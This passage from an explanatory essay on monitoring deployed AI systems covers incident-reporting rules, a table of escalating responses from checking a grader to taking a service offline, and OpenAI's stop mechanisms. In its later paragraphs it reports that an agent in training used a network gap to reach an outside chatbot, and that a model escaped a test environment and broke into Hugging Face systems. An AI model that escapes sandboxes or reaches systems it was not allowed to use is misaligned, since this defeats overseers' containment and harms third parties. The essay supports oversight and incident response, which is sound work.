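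Rules for medical devices come closer to the surveyor's two-stage rule. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers must report serious incidents individually. They must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could substantially change the balance of benefit and risk. Manufacturers must state in advance how many incidents they expect and how they will test for an increase. The EU rules therefore include a baseline, a significance test and a limit, though the limit is a judgement rather than a number. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

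In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends monitoring deployed AI systems but sets no numerical limits.

A company can therefore take its deadlines from the law, but not its alarm limit. If it labels 1,000 answers a day, it needs 80 days to detect that the failure rate has doubled from 1 in 10,000. A company with 15 days to report a serious incident needs a way to find individual failures, including a channel for user complaints that someone checks every day.

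### From checking a reading to stopping the service

With uncertain measurements and a rough limit, a company needs responses that it can start cheaply and strengthen as evidence accumulates, much like the five alert levels at Wolf Creek Dam. For a chatbot they might look like this:

| Response | What prompts it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Check the reading | More flagged answers than chance would explain | Tests the grader on anchor cases, looks for logging faults and lists recent changes |
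| Sample more | The grader and the logs seem sound | Has people label more answers, especially on the affected topic |
| Restrict | People confirm failures in one topic or tool | Blocks that use or passes the questions to staff |
| Roll back | The failures began with an update | Restores the previous version |
| Stop | Failures could cause serious harm and no version is known to be safe | Takes the service offline |

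The evidence needed for a response should depend on the effort and harm the response involves. Checking the grader takes an hour or two, so a weak signal is enough. Taking the service offline harms people who rely on it, so that decision needs either strong evidence or the prospect of very serious harm. The freeway ban took only part of Waymo's service offline, since its cars kept running on city streets.

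The company also has to allow for the time each response takes. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to see that the model was misbehaving. Late on Sunday it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A limit that leaves less time than this is too high, as in the levee example.

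Stopping can be much faster if a company prepares for it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy document published in November 2026, covers models from training to public release. For research work, but not the public chatbot, OpenAI has built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it also stops the output if the system itself breaks down. The US Army Corps of Engineers similarly treats a stuck inclinometer probe as a crossed limit.

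People can take much longer than 35 seconds to decide. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the policy, describes a case from September 20. An AI agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, although it was supposed to have no internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

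OpenAI already had a rule meant to prevent such delays. Since August, the company had expected staff to pause any activity that triggered a highest-priority alert unless they could show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September alert was highest-priority, the pause came about two hours late. The rule is sensible because it places the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as at Wolf Creek Dam.

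This rule doesn't involve a failure rate. OpenAI adopted it after one of its models escaped a test environment in July and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't need to know how often models do this before deciding to act.

A single failure can be statistically significant. With 95% confidence, one failure in n outputs shows that the failure rate is at least 0.05/n. If a company's limit for fatal answers is one in 10 million and a chatbot gives its first within 100,000 answers, the rate is at least one in 2 million, five times the limit. Even under the confidence-of-exceedance rule, the alarm would sound at that first failure.

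A company can list such events before launch: an answer that could kill someone, an agent that gets past its restrictions, or private data sent to a stranger. Any of them should lead to at least a restriction while people investigate, even if nobody was harmed. OpenAI's policy likewise calls for an investigation whenever a safeguard fails, whether or not it caused damage.
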